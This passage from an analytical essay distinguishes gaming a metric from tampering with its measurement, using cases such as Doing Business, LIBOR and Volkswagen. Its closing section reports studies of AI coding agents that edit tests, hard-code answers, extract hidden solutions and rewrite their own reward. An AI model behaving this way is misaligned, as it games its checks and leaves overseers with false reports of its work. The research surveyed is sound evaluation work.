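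On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces jobs figures used to judge his own administration. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported that employers added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and had cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Trump claimed, without offering evidence, that McEntarfer had "faked" the numbers. The revisions were unusually large, but the bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*.

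The president had the power to dismiss the commissioner, and doing so changed no figures, so the dismissal is acceptable by the authority criterion. But the next commissioner knows that a weak jobs report may lead to dismissal, and producing these reports involves judgement calls, much as classifying assaults does. The dismissal is therefore a threat to the measurement, though it is not evidence that anyone has since altered it.

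The White House withdrew its first choice to succeed McEntarfer, E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, after criticism of his qualifications. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015, and he took office four days later. The vote was 51 to 47, compared with 86 to 8 for McEntarfer, but it covered dozens of nominees at once (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*), so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Matsumoto had told senators he was committed to the bureau's independence.

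The bureau he took over had been "knee-capped" by cuts, according to Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. She expected whistleblowers to expose any meddling, and thought the loss of trust and resources might do more lasting harm than meddling would. The bureau was still publishing its monthly jobs report at the end of 2026, including the one for November.

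### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The countries were the measured parties, and the overseers were the investors, governments and citizens who relied on the ranking. The Bank did the measuring but also stood to gain from the results.

In 2017 the World Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital and needed China's support. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their country's rank of 78th in *Doing Business* did not reflect their reforms. The next report, finished and approved for printing, ranked China 85th because countries ranked near it had improved faster. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes what happened in the following days.

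Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate where China would rank if Hong Kong's data were included. It would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff next considered using only the better of China's two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average. That would have helped rival countries as well. Finally, a few managers looked for data points that raised a "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage elsewhere. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th.

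Georgieva later said that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings, according to the Press Herald. The investigators did not accuse the Chinese officials of anything improper. If the investigators are right, the judge tampered with the measure to benefit the measured party, which may have done no more than complain.

The changes to the 2020 report are harder to judge by who had the authority to make them, because the Bank had not written its rules down. Simeon Djankov, who oversaw the report by then, ordered staff not to count three of Azerbaijan's reforms, although an internal check had confirmed most of the country's data. He also brought forward a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that Azerbaijan's reforms were suspect and that the new method was more accurate. Staff said that the Bank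 never announced and applied a new method in the same year, but nobody could produce a written rule against it. Machen and colleagues conclude that some of his changes were "plausibly justifiable" and broke only unwritten rules. The Bank discontinued the report in 2021.

### Choosing among honest judges

A measured party can also choose its judge without interfering with any of them. Companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds need credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions on how likely they are to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, typically chooses and pays the agency, as companies do with their auditors. Seeking out the agency with the most favourable opinion is called *rating shopping*.

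Suppose an issuer deserves a rating of 60 out of 100, and three agencies honestly rate it 52, 59 and 69. The issuer publishes only the 69, so investors see a rating nine points too high, even though nobody changed a formula.

This happens on average too, not just with a lucky set of ratings. If each agency's error follows an independent normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the highest of *n* ratings will exceed the truth by an expected

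0 for *n* = 1, about 0.56σ for *n* = 2, and about 0.85σ for *n* = 3.

With σ at 10 points, an issuer that asks three agencies can expect to publish a rating of about 68.5. An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three could subtract the excess, but a published 68 looks the same whether it came from the only agency consulted or was picked from three. The bias shrinks if the agencies use similar methods, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. It grows if the agencies realise that leniency wins customers and stop rating honestly.

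The issuer passes the test of authority, because it may hire any agency it likes, and it also passes the test of literal truth. It fails the causal criterion if investors were meant to see a typical rating, because the expected gain from shopping would disappear if the published rating were replaced with one from an agency drawn at random. Rating shopping is then input tampering by selection, like the case of the air monitors that were off on bad days. If the rules openly let the issuer choose the agency, rating shopping is closer to the case of the school that keeps weak pupils out of the examination.

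The World Bank's plan to use whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better was the same manoeuvre within a single index. Staff dropped the plan because the rule would have applied to every country, which made it hard to use to favour China alone. Instead, they changed individual data points, including data on China's law on secured loans, which had no counterpart elsewhere.

### Winning over the judge

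Ordinary persuasion falls between choosing a judge and corrupting one. A finance minister is supposed to present the country well, and a head teacher showing an inspector round the school will not start with its faults. Such contact can improve a measurement, because someone who knows the trade may spot a mistake that a statistician has missed. When clothing led Argentina's price rises, Lavagna received textile manufacturers who doubted INDEC's method, and he later did the same for restaurant and hotel owners, according to El Cronista's *Se despide el IPC*.

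It is hard to tell from the final record alone whether a score was corrected or tampered with, as the *Doing Business* score for China's law on secured loans shows. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and the *Doing Business* team had at first declined to give China full credit. If Chinese officials had changed the team's mind with a good legal argument, the same increase would have been a correction. Instead, the managers decided that China needed a higher score, looked for points they could defend, and used the legal question as an excuse.

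We can therefore ask whether the judge would have made the change for a party with the same evidence and nothing to offer. A small country with an identical law and no role in the Bank's finances would presumably have kept its lower score. This is harder to answer when favours build up over years. The Bank sold advice to governments, some of it on how to do better in *Doing Business*, and Saudi Arabia was a large customer. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting that the advice would bring significant gains. That September his team raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it ahead of Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Machen and colleagues found that the Bank's advisory staff had lobbied the team on behalf of their clients. Nobody needed to offer a bribe, because a better score for the client also made the Bank's advice look good.

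### Conditions for an honest revision

The failures above suggest what authority lacks. An official who can choose among several defensible rules after seeing the results is in the position of the issuer with several ratings, so the revision should be announced before anyone knows whom it will favour. Outsiders need published reasons in order to check whether the new rule serves the goal. They also need the old series to continue for a while, because it lets them separate progress from the change of rule. If R₀ and R₁ are the old and new rules, and O₀ and O₁ are last year's and this year's information, then

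R₁(O₁) − R₀(O₀) = [R₀(O₁) − R₀(O₀)] + [R₁(O₁) − R₀(O₁)].

The first bracket is the change the old rule would have shown, and the second is the effect of the new rule. In Louisiana, where both definitions applied to the same year's eighth-grade mathematics results, the first bracket was zero and the second was 37 percentage points.

The fourth condition is that whoever decides on a change should have no stake in the result. Announcing the change early does not protect against self-interest if its effect is easy to predict. For example, a government planning to cut electricity subsidies knows in advance which consumer price basket will show lower inflation.

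In July 2024 the Oklahoma commission entitled to set *cut scores*, the lowest marks that count as proficient, approved lower ones. Martinez-Keel (2024) reported that proficiency rates jumped, although internal records indicated that real gains had been stagnant. The education department, which had developed the new marks with committees of teachers, did not announce the change until journalists found out. Martinez-Keel (2025) reported in *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore ‘truth and transparency’ to student testing* that experts later hired by the commission concluded that the department had given it incomplete information. One expert thought the commission had probably seen less than half of what it needed. In May 2025 the commission restored the earlier marks. When rates fell, the State of Oklahoma told districts in *Understanding Oklahoma’s 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) that pupils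 were not doing worse.

| Change | Announced before the results? | Reasons published? | Old series alongside? | Decided without a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's data, *Doing Business 2018* | No | No | No | No |
| Oklahoma's lower marks, 2024 | No | No | Only in internal records | Partly: the department shaped the choice |
| Oklahoma's return to the earlier marks, 2025 | Yes | Yes | The earlier series resumed | Mostly, and against the state's apparent interest |
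| Argentina's new basket, as planned | Yes | In outline | Yes, linked to the old one | Mostly, but the government chose the date |
| Argentina's postponement, 2026 | Eight days before | Yes | Only the old series remained | No |

The conditions sort the clear cases well enough, but some are more useful than others. Argentina gave a reason for its postponement and left the old series intact, and the objection rests almost entirely on who decided and when. Published reasons are easy to supply, because a party that wants a particular result can usually find a respectable argument for it. An old series can be expensive to maintain and may lose its meaning. When Wyoming replaced its tests, an official likened comparing the results before and after to comparing apples and oranges, and nobody could have run the old test on pupils taught for the new one.

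A judge without a stake is the hardest condition to meet, because the people who understand a measure best often work in the field it covers. Illinois recruited 147 teachers to recommend new cut scores in 2025, had outside experts monitor the process and explained its reasons at length, according to ISBE, the state's board of education. The teachers knew what pupils of each age can do, but they also belonged to the system that the scores would be used to judge. Chalkbeat's *More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show* (2025) reports that the state announced the cut scores in August and applied them to tests pupils had taken in the spring. Illinois therefore met the condition on reasons but only half met the one on timing. In Oklahoma, the commission that the education department asked to approve the lower cut scores had less of a stake than the department but also less information.

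A fixed timetable reduces the need for a disinterested judge. International statistical bodies generally recommend updating a price basket every five to ten years. A government bound to such a schedule could not pick a convenient year for the change or delay it until inflation had fallen. Argentina had no such obligation, but INDEC had published a date for its revision, so everyone could see that the government was responsible when it cancelled the revision a week beforehand.

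## What was intended, and where the law draws the line

Most of the conditions for an honest revision guard against bad motives. If motive is the real worry, perhaps we should ask about it directly and say that tampering is what people do when they mean to deceive. The argument has three steps:

1. Gaming and tampering leave the overseer with the same misleading number.
2. What makes tampering worse is the aim to deceive.
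3. So intent separates the two.

In the invented hospital, needless admissions and forged departure times both raised the figure from 90 per cent to 95. But the needless admissions left a true record of when each patient moved and to which ward, so an auditor could still work out what had happened. The forged times replaced the real ones, so nobody can recover the real waits from the hospital's files. A researcher who later used those files to study whether long waits harm patients would also get false data. This loss of information is a reason, independent of motive, to think tampering is worse than gaming.

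People who game a metric can also mean to deceive. A manager who moves 50 patients to wards at three hours and 55 minutes, so that the ministry will believe care has improved, is trying to mislead the ministry with true records.

People can also tamper in good faith. Suppose a clerk wrongly believes that the clock by the exit runs ten minutes fast, so she subtracts ten minutes from every departure time. A patient who left after four hours and five minutes now appears to have met the limit, and the score rises. By the causal criterion this is input tampering, even though the clerk was trying to make the record more accurate.

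Even if deceit did explain why tampering is worse, it wouldn't follow that intent defines tampering. Intent separates murder from manslaughter, but both are killings, and a court has to establish the killing before it asks about intent. Similarly, intent might affect only how much we blame someone for tampering.

### Distortion without a plotter

The argument from intent also depends on somebody having had the intention. Suppose the hospital again sees 900 of its 1,000 patients in time, and three members of staff have each fallen into a convenient habit. The receptionist starts the clock when patients finish their forms, which brings 25 late patients inside the limit. A nurse rounds departure times down, which brings in another 15. An analyst drops records with a missing time, and 11 of these belong to late patients, because staff forget to enter times on the busiest nights. The hospital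 reports 940 of 989, or 95 per cent. No one habit alone would have raised the figure above 93 per cent.

All three habits raise the score, though the staff may never have discussed them. A receptionist who started the clock too early would record extra late patients, and a manager would soon ask about them. Nobody asks about a patient recorded as on time, so after a year or two the habits that survive are mostly the ones that raise the score. Something similar may have happened in the English and Welsh police forces that failed to record so many crimes, since inspectors mostly blamed weak supervision.

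Correcting any of the three habits would lower the score, so under the causal criterion the whole gain is input tampering. An investigator looking for an aim to deceive will find none. The managers who saw the figure rise and didn't ask why could be blamed for carelessness or, at worst, wilful blindness.

### Interfering with a monitor

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, directly protects the monitoring it requires. It punishes anyone who knowingly "falsifies, tampers with, renders inaccurate, or fails to install" a required monitoring device or method, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *US EPA and DOJ Bring Criminal Prosecution for Tampering* (2018). The maximum sentence for a first offense is two years in prison. EPA's *Criminal Provisions Clean Air Act* lists acting knowingly among the elements a prosecutor must prove, but does not list intent to deceive.

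California's legislators evidently saw a difference between tampering with a monitor and falsifying a document. Under California Health and Safety Code § 42400.3.5, a person who makes a required monitor inaccurate need only have done so "knowingly", while a person who falsifies a document must have acted "knowingly and with intent to deceive". One possible reason is that people often make false entries by mistake but rarely disable a monitor without noticing.

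The EPA accused the owner and operator of a power plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, of tampering with the plant's continuous emissions monitor between January 2009 and March 2011, as Brogdon, Dixon and Campbell (2016) report. This is the plainest form of the federal offence, which covers a monitoring "method" as well as the equipment. Sidley notes that the EPA has long used the offence against owners who manipulated *stack tests*, which measure what comes out of a chimney, by not running the plant normally during the test. The instrument can be accurate in such a test, but its reading doesn't represent the plant's ordinary pollution because the owner has changed how the plant runs.

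The offence therefore depends mainly on what was changed. Truth also matters, because the law uses the words "renders inaccurate", and so does authority, because the offence covers only monitors that the law requires. A plant may pollute less whenever it likes and do as it pleases with a sensor that no rule requires.

Courts still have to decide what counts as the measuring instrument. Coiteux, the co-owner of a Washington State body shop that federal agents searched in 2021, had helped reprogram the diagnostic systems of vehicles with disabled pollution controls so that no warning light came on. A jury convicted her of tampering with a monitoring device. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) describes her argument on appeal that a diagnostic system is not such a device, because it reports faults in the controls and doesn't measure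 what leaves the exhaust. The law firm thinks the conviction was wrong, but other trial courts had sided with the government.

Arnold & Porter also find it odd that removing pollution controls, which makes the air dirtier, brings only civil penalties, while disabling the dashboard light that signals the removal was a felony on the government's theory. This is less odd if the offence exists to protect measurements, but a dashboard light is a poor example of a measurement that regulators rely on.

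Early in 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing such prosecutions, though it may still seek civil penalties, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. Arnold & Porter call the legal theory behind the prosecutions "novel", while CBS News called the theory behind ending them "new and untested".

The legal vocabulary doesn't help separate gaming a metric from interfering with its measurement either. In the part of the Act on vehicles, EHS Daily Advisor explains, "tampering" means removing or disabling the emissions controls themselves, which changes the pollution but not how it is measured.

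### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Nobody interfered with the laboratory's equipment. The analysers correctly measured the exhaust gas, and the laboratory correctly compared the result with the limit.

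In an invented example, the limit is 40 milligrams per kilometre, and a car emits 30 in an 11-kilometre test and 600 on the road. The recorded 30 is accurate, but if the car lasts for 200,000 kilometres, the test covers only about one kilometre in 18,000, so despite its test result, the car exceeds the limit for nearly all the distance it travels.

On a strict reading this is gaming, because the company changed what the car did and the instrument accurately measured the change, just as the stations did when American cities cut pollution on monitored days. By Armstrong's criterion it looks more like tampering, because the air was clean only where the laboratory was sampling. The software's makers clearly meant to deceive, but so did the hospital manager who arranged needless admissions, which means intent does little to distinguish gaming from tampering.

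The test was supposed to show how the same car would perform in ordinary use. The waiting ambulances were hard to classify because nobody had written down the assumption behind the measurement, but American regulators had written theirs down before Volkswagen violated it. They prohibit a *defeat device*, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 86.004-2 Definitions*, the version for heavy vehicles, describes as a control device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use. The wording varies a little between kinds of vehicle, and an older version for off-road engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 89.107 Defeat devices*, comes even closer to what Volkswagen did. It describes a device that "senses operation outside normal emission test conditions" and then weakens the controls.

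With that condition in place, we can apply the causal criterion again. When the car is tested with its road settings, as intended, the reading jumps from 30 to 600. The gain came from the measurement process, at the sampling step, because the laboratory was testing the car in a state in which no customer would drive it. Volkswagen's software was therefore input tampering. The cities that cleaned up on monitored days used much the same trick, but no rule required them to behave the same on the other five days, so their case remains gaming.

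The definition depends on what the device does and when, not on why anyone installed it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.409-78*, the version for motorcycles, lists three exceptions. A manufacturer may weaken the controls to protect the vehicle from damage or accident, as far as starting and warming up the engine requires, or in conditions that the official test substantially includes. In the last case, the test would register the extra pollution, so the manufacturer would gain nothing. An engine that runs dirtier at speeds beyond the test also seems to fall outside the definition, as long as no device turns the controls down.

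The exception for protecting the vehicle leaves room for argument, since almost any engine lasts longer if its pollution controls work less hard, so regulators put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. According to the eCFR, the official online code, the EPA can test a suspect design in normal driving conditions, and the manufacturer must then show that the design doesn't weaken the controls there except as the definition allows. The EPA doesn't have to identify the engineer who thought of it. Under the Act, people who make, sell or install such parts are liable only if they know or "should know" what the part is for, so a garage owner who deliberately avoided asking would still be liable.

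Intent matters more once a case becomes criminal. Fitting a defeat device is a civil violation, but the criminal charges Volkswagen pleaded guilty to in 2017 were for deceiving regulators and customers and obstructing the investigation.

### False opinions about interest rates

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was once the world's most widely used benchmark interest rate, and contracts worth over $300 trillion referred to it. Each day, every bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow. For a panel of 16, the administrator's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. Many of these banks held contracts whose value depended on the result.

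In November 2005, for example, Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told the London colleague who made the bank's submissions that his traders would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate. The colleague submitted 4.295 per cent instead of 4.29. The other seven rates in the average were all 4.29, so the published rate rose to 4.29063. Connolly's traders had $15 billion tied to that rate, and one month's extra interest on that amount comes to about $7,800.

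Calling the submission false is hard because the banks usually hadn't borrowed. They were estimating what they would have paid if they had asked, and several answers could be reasonable. An American appeals court reversed Connolly's conviction in 2022, holding that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, "irrespective of its motivation". The UK Supreme Court pointed out in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025) that an inflated submission could never be false on that test, since a bank can always borrow by offering to pay too much.

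The British judges took a different line in the case of Tom Hayes, a trader whom a jury had convicted in 2015 of conspiring to manipulate the yen rate. They held that a submission stated the submitter's opinion, so it was false if the submitter did not hold that opinion. The trial judge had told the jury that any regard for the bank's commercial interests automatically made a submission dishonest. That was an error, because a self-interested motive is evidence that someone lied but does not make a statement untrue. The court quashed the conviction but noted that a properly directed jury could have convicted him on ample evidence.

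The case involved three separate questions that the argument from intent combines. The court agreed that LIBOR's definition did not allow banks to consider their own trading advantage, so a submitter who did so broke the benchmark's rules. Whether the submission was false depended on what the submitter believed. Conspiracy to defraud also required an agreement, dishonest means and an intention to harm someone's interests. None of this would cover the hospital's three habits, because the staff had no agreement.

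Since 2012 Britain has also had a specific offence of making a "false or misleading" statement for use in setting a benchmark. The person must know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about it. The offence therefore does not cover honest opinions, even if they happen to suit the bank.

A harder case is a submitter who honestly thinks the rate lies between 2.50 and 2.53 per cent, considers the figures in that range equally good, and picks 2.50 because a trader wants a low one. Hayes said he had only ever asked for choices of this kind. His submitter is like the police officers with a hundred borderline assaults, each of which the rules let them record either way. The court left it to a jury to decide whether such a figure is a genuine opinion. No jury will decide that, because the Serious Fraud Office isn't seeking a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court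 quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions* (2025).

### Earnings within the accounting rules

Accountants have argued for longer about choices of this kind. Dechow and Skinner (2000), in *Earnings management*, divide them into fraud, which breaks the accounting rules; earnings management, which stays within the rules but aims to mislead; and legitimate discretion, which stays within the rules and doesn't aim to mislead. Intent therefore separates the two permitted kinds, but it can't separate fraud from earnings management because, as Sack explains in *Earnings Management*, both involve an aim to distort the company's results.

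Becker (2003), summarizing the article, gives the example of a software company that records part of its income later because it owes customers support after each sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company sells 100, 60 and 100 in three successive years and records half of each year's sales a year late. It reports 30 + 50 = 80 in the second year and 50 + 30 = 80 in the third, although sales rose from 60 to 100. The managers used their discretion properly if they chose this method because support costs money, but the same accounts are earnings management if they chose it to hit a profit forecast.

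Ning (2005), in *The Theoretical Framework of Earnings Management*, objects that nobody can observe intent and that a legitimate practice deserves no blame whatever the motive. The first objection is a serious problem for researchers, who see only the accounts, but Ning's own definition of earnings manipulation also relies on intent, since it begins with managers taking "deliberate steps" towards a desired figure. The second objection seems hasty, because investors who take a steady 80 for steady sales have been misled whether or not the method was allowed.

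Dechow and Skinner's example suggests another test, which is whether the problem would remain if the company explained its method to investors. Becker thinks academics would mostly say no, although Dechow and Skinner expected the Securities and Exchange Commission to keep objecting. An advantage of disclosure is that an outsider can check it.

In law, fraud also requires intent. ACFE's *Cooking the Books* (2021), a training text from an association of fraud examiners, defines this as the intent "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". A line drawn at the accounting rules is much easier to police, but it still lets managers make flattering choices within the rules and make real business decisions for the sake of the figures. American managers came to rely more on such business decisions after 2002.

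### Real trades in the fixing window

Some benchmarks are calculated from actual trades instead of opinions, so nobody can submit a false figure. Suppose the official oil price is the average of all trades in the last minute before 4 pm. A trader holds contracts on 10 million barrels that pay her more if the official price rises. Oil is trading at $80.00. During that minute she buys 200,000 barrels, which pushes the price steadily up to $80.20, and then it falls back. The official price comes out at $80.10, so her contracts gain $1 million. She paid an average of $80.10 for her oil, so she loses $20,000 when she sells it at $80.00.

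Every purchase was real, and the administrator averaged the prices correctly. The trader had the authority to buy oil at 3.59 pm, as anyone does. This is gaming under the causal criterion, because she changed the market and the measurement worked as intended. It is closer to tampering under Armstrong's criterion, because she raised the price only in the minute that counted, much as pumping air into a dome around a barometer raises the pressure only where it is measured.

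Now suppose that an oil refinery buys 200,000 barrels in the same minute because it needs them that evening. The purchase has the same effect on the price and the official figure, but nobody would accuse the refinery of wrongdoing, because it bought for a different reason.

British law therefore relies on intent more in this case than in any of the others. A second offence in the 2012 Act covers conduct that creates a false or misleading impression of an investment's price or value, if the person intends to create that impression and knows that it may affect a benchmark. The truth criterion still applies, but to the impression, which is false because the trader's purchases suggest a demand for oil that doesn't exist. The prosecutor has to prove this by showing what the trades were for, because examining the trades themselves won't reveal it. The offence doesn't cover the refinery or anyone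 else who trades in the window for ordinary reasons.

This helps to explain why American regulators could ban defeat devices without requiring proof of intent. Manufacturers have only a few honest reasons to weaken a car's pollution controls, so a regulator can list those exceptions and prohibit everything else. Traders have too many honest reasons for buying oil at a particular minute for a regulator to list them all.

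A trader can also have honest and dishonest reasons for the same trades. In November 2014 British and American regulators fined several large banks over traders' attempts to move exchange-rate benchmarks, including one set from trades in a window around 4 pm in London. Banks often promise to sell clients currency at that benchmark rate, and buying the currency during the window is a sensible way to avoid a loss. A bank that needs 150 million euros for its clients and buys 200 million has an honest use for three-quarters of its purchases. Another bank might need all 200 million but deliberately buy them in a way that pushes up the rate, so that its clients pay more. Every purchase then has an honest use, but the benchmark still moves the way the bank wanted.

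## AI agents and the programs that score them

Coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software, should be easier to judge than currency traders. A prosecutor who wants to know why a trader bought currency just before 4 pm has to infer it from messages and orders. A coding agent is scored by a program whose files the overseer can list, and the computer can log every command the agent runs.

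The scorer usually consists of *tests*, short programs that run the agent's code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose a developer who wants a program to recognise leap years supplies three tests, which check that 2024 is a leap year and that 2023 and 1900 are not. The agent's first attempt treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes two tests and fails on 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

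The agent could add the rule about centuries, which is what the developer wants. It could instead add an exception for 1900 alone, and the program would then pass all three tests but get 2100 wrong. This is gaming, because the tests run as intended on a program that the agent has fitted to them. Or the agent could open the test file and change the expected answer for 1900, which is scoring-rule tampering.

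The developer can tell the exception from the edit by restoring the original test file and running it again. The program with the exception still passes all three tests, while the one whose test file was edited passes only two. This check takes seconds, but a health ministry can't rerun a night in an emergency department.

### From gaming to rewriting the reward

One early worry was that a model that learns to game its tasks might go on to tamper with its reward. Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models on a series of tasks that offered more and more scope for gaming. Some of the models then rewrote the program that computed their own reward, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiment.

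The models tampered in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, but they still did so after the experimenters retrained them not to game the earlier tasks, and after training them to be harmless. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as only "weakly plausible", mainly because ordinary training may never present a model with such a sequence of tasks. The experiment shows that gaming can lead to tampering, but gives little idea of how often it would in practice.

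### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments used agents much like those that programmers use at work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing sets of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any agent that passed had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. It passed 54 per cent in a second version of that set, where two tests required different answers to the same question. On short programming puzzles with one altered test, it passed 2.9 per cent.

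All the agents had instructions not to modify the tests. In the version with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, still edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 divided their cheats among four methods, including editing the tests and writing special cases, as in the leap-year example.

Another of the four is harder to classify. The agent leaves the test file alone but returns an answer built to count as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Restoring the original test file changes nothing, because nobody edited it, so an overseer who relied on a list of protected files would call this gaming. But the scorer is supposed to compare the answer with the right one, and here the answer itself determines the result of that comparison, so tampering seems the better label. Even when the scorer is a program, a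 list of files only approximates its boundary, and someone still has to say what each part of the scorer is for.

The wording of the task also affects how often models cheat. When asked to write a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the contradictory puzzles. When told to stop and report a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and o3 on 33 per cent. No program could both follow the description and pass all the tests, so some of the cheating under the first instructions may reflect an unclear goal.

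Cheating is rarer in ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems and gave them free access to the test files. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, for example tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used an automated review to look for similar behaviour in training runs of Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's own models.

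| Agent and tasks | Fitted code to known tests | Altered tests or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code, same problems | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI, same problems | 0% | 0.7% |
| Codex, 9 faulty problems | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Code, same problems | 33% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI, same problems | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen-Turbo, training tasks | 30% | 8–12% |

The last figure is a range because the Qwen Team counted two kinds of alteration separately, and one run could contain both. Agents altered the tests or their expected answers in 3.7 per cent of runs. They altered the surrounding test setup, such as the settings that control which tests are used, in 8.3 per cent.

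These rates probably overstate tampering. In one of the team's examples, the agent had only added a new test file, apparently to reproduce the fault it was meant to fix. The runs with alterations also passed less often than average, at 47 and 41 per cent against 60 per cent overall. This may be because the team had already closed some of the obvious loopholes, or because agents are more likely to make alterations on tasks they are failing. Many of these runs were probably attempts at tampering that gained nothing.

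Gabor and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes deleted the test files after solving a problem correctly, probably because its training had taught it to clean up its own files. In another case it edited the test script before its last run, although its solution also passed the original script. The researchers count the edit as reward hacking but not the deletions. By the causal criterion neither is tampering, because the score would have been the same with the files intact, so a log that shows a changed test file is not enough to establish tampering.

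Fitting code to tests is harder to measure, because an agent can do it without leaving any obvious special case. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked one feature at a time. It then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, and measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

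One agent was plainly gaming its tests when it produced a "compiler" (a program that translates code for a machine to run) that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But a program can also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones because its author lacked the skill to make its parts work together. Weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on the two kinds of test, which fits incompetence at least as well as gaming. The gap shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but someone has to read the program to find out why.

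Training may make gaming more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems at length. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of the eight settings involved no code. In one of these, a customer service agent had instructions to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the experimenters checked whether it left out the angry ones. An agent that does so is tampering with the sample, like an official who turns off an air monitor on bad days, but the experimenters counted this together with ordinary gaming.

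### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators still have to score runs that contain these shortcuts, whatever they call them. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

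METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, which is its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded those runs and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The third estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

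The choice of how to count cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (three out of six) if the cheating runs are dropped, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. These tasks would therefore be beyond the model's horizon on the first count, exactly at it on the second and well within it on the third.

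Counting the four cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, though it may not have tried. Dropping the runs assumes that their tasks were no harder or easier than the rest. Counting the runs as successes measures how well the model can get a task accepted by whatever means.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, which covers both gaming and tampering. Separating the two wouldn't show whether a model could have solved the task, because we don't know that whether it edits a test or fits its answer to the test.

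In one of METR's examples, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The Qwen Team found something similar in 4.3 per cent of its runs, in which the agent looked up the published fix for the fault it was working on. Those runs passed 72 per cent of the time, well above average. A company that only wants its software repaired might be content with a copied fix, provided it has the right to use it. The same run is worthless to someone measuring or training the model's own ability. The tests were intact and the code may have been correct in both cases, so the cases differ only in the purpose of the score.

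### Learning how the scorer works

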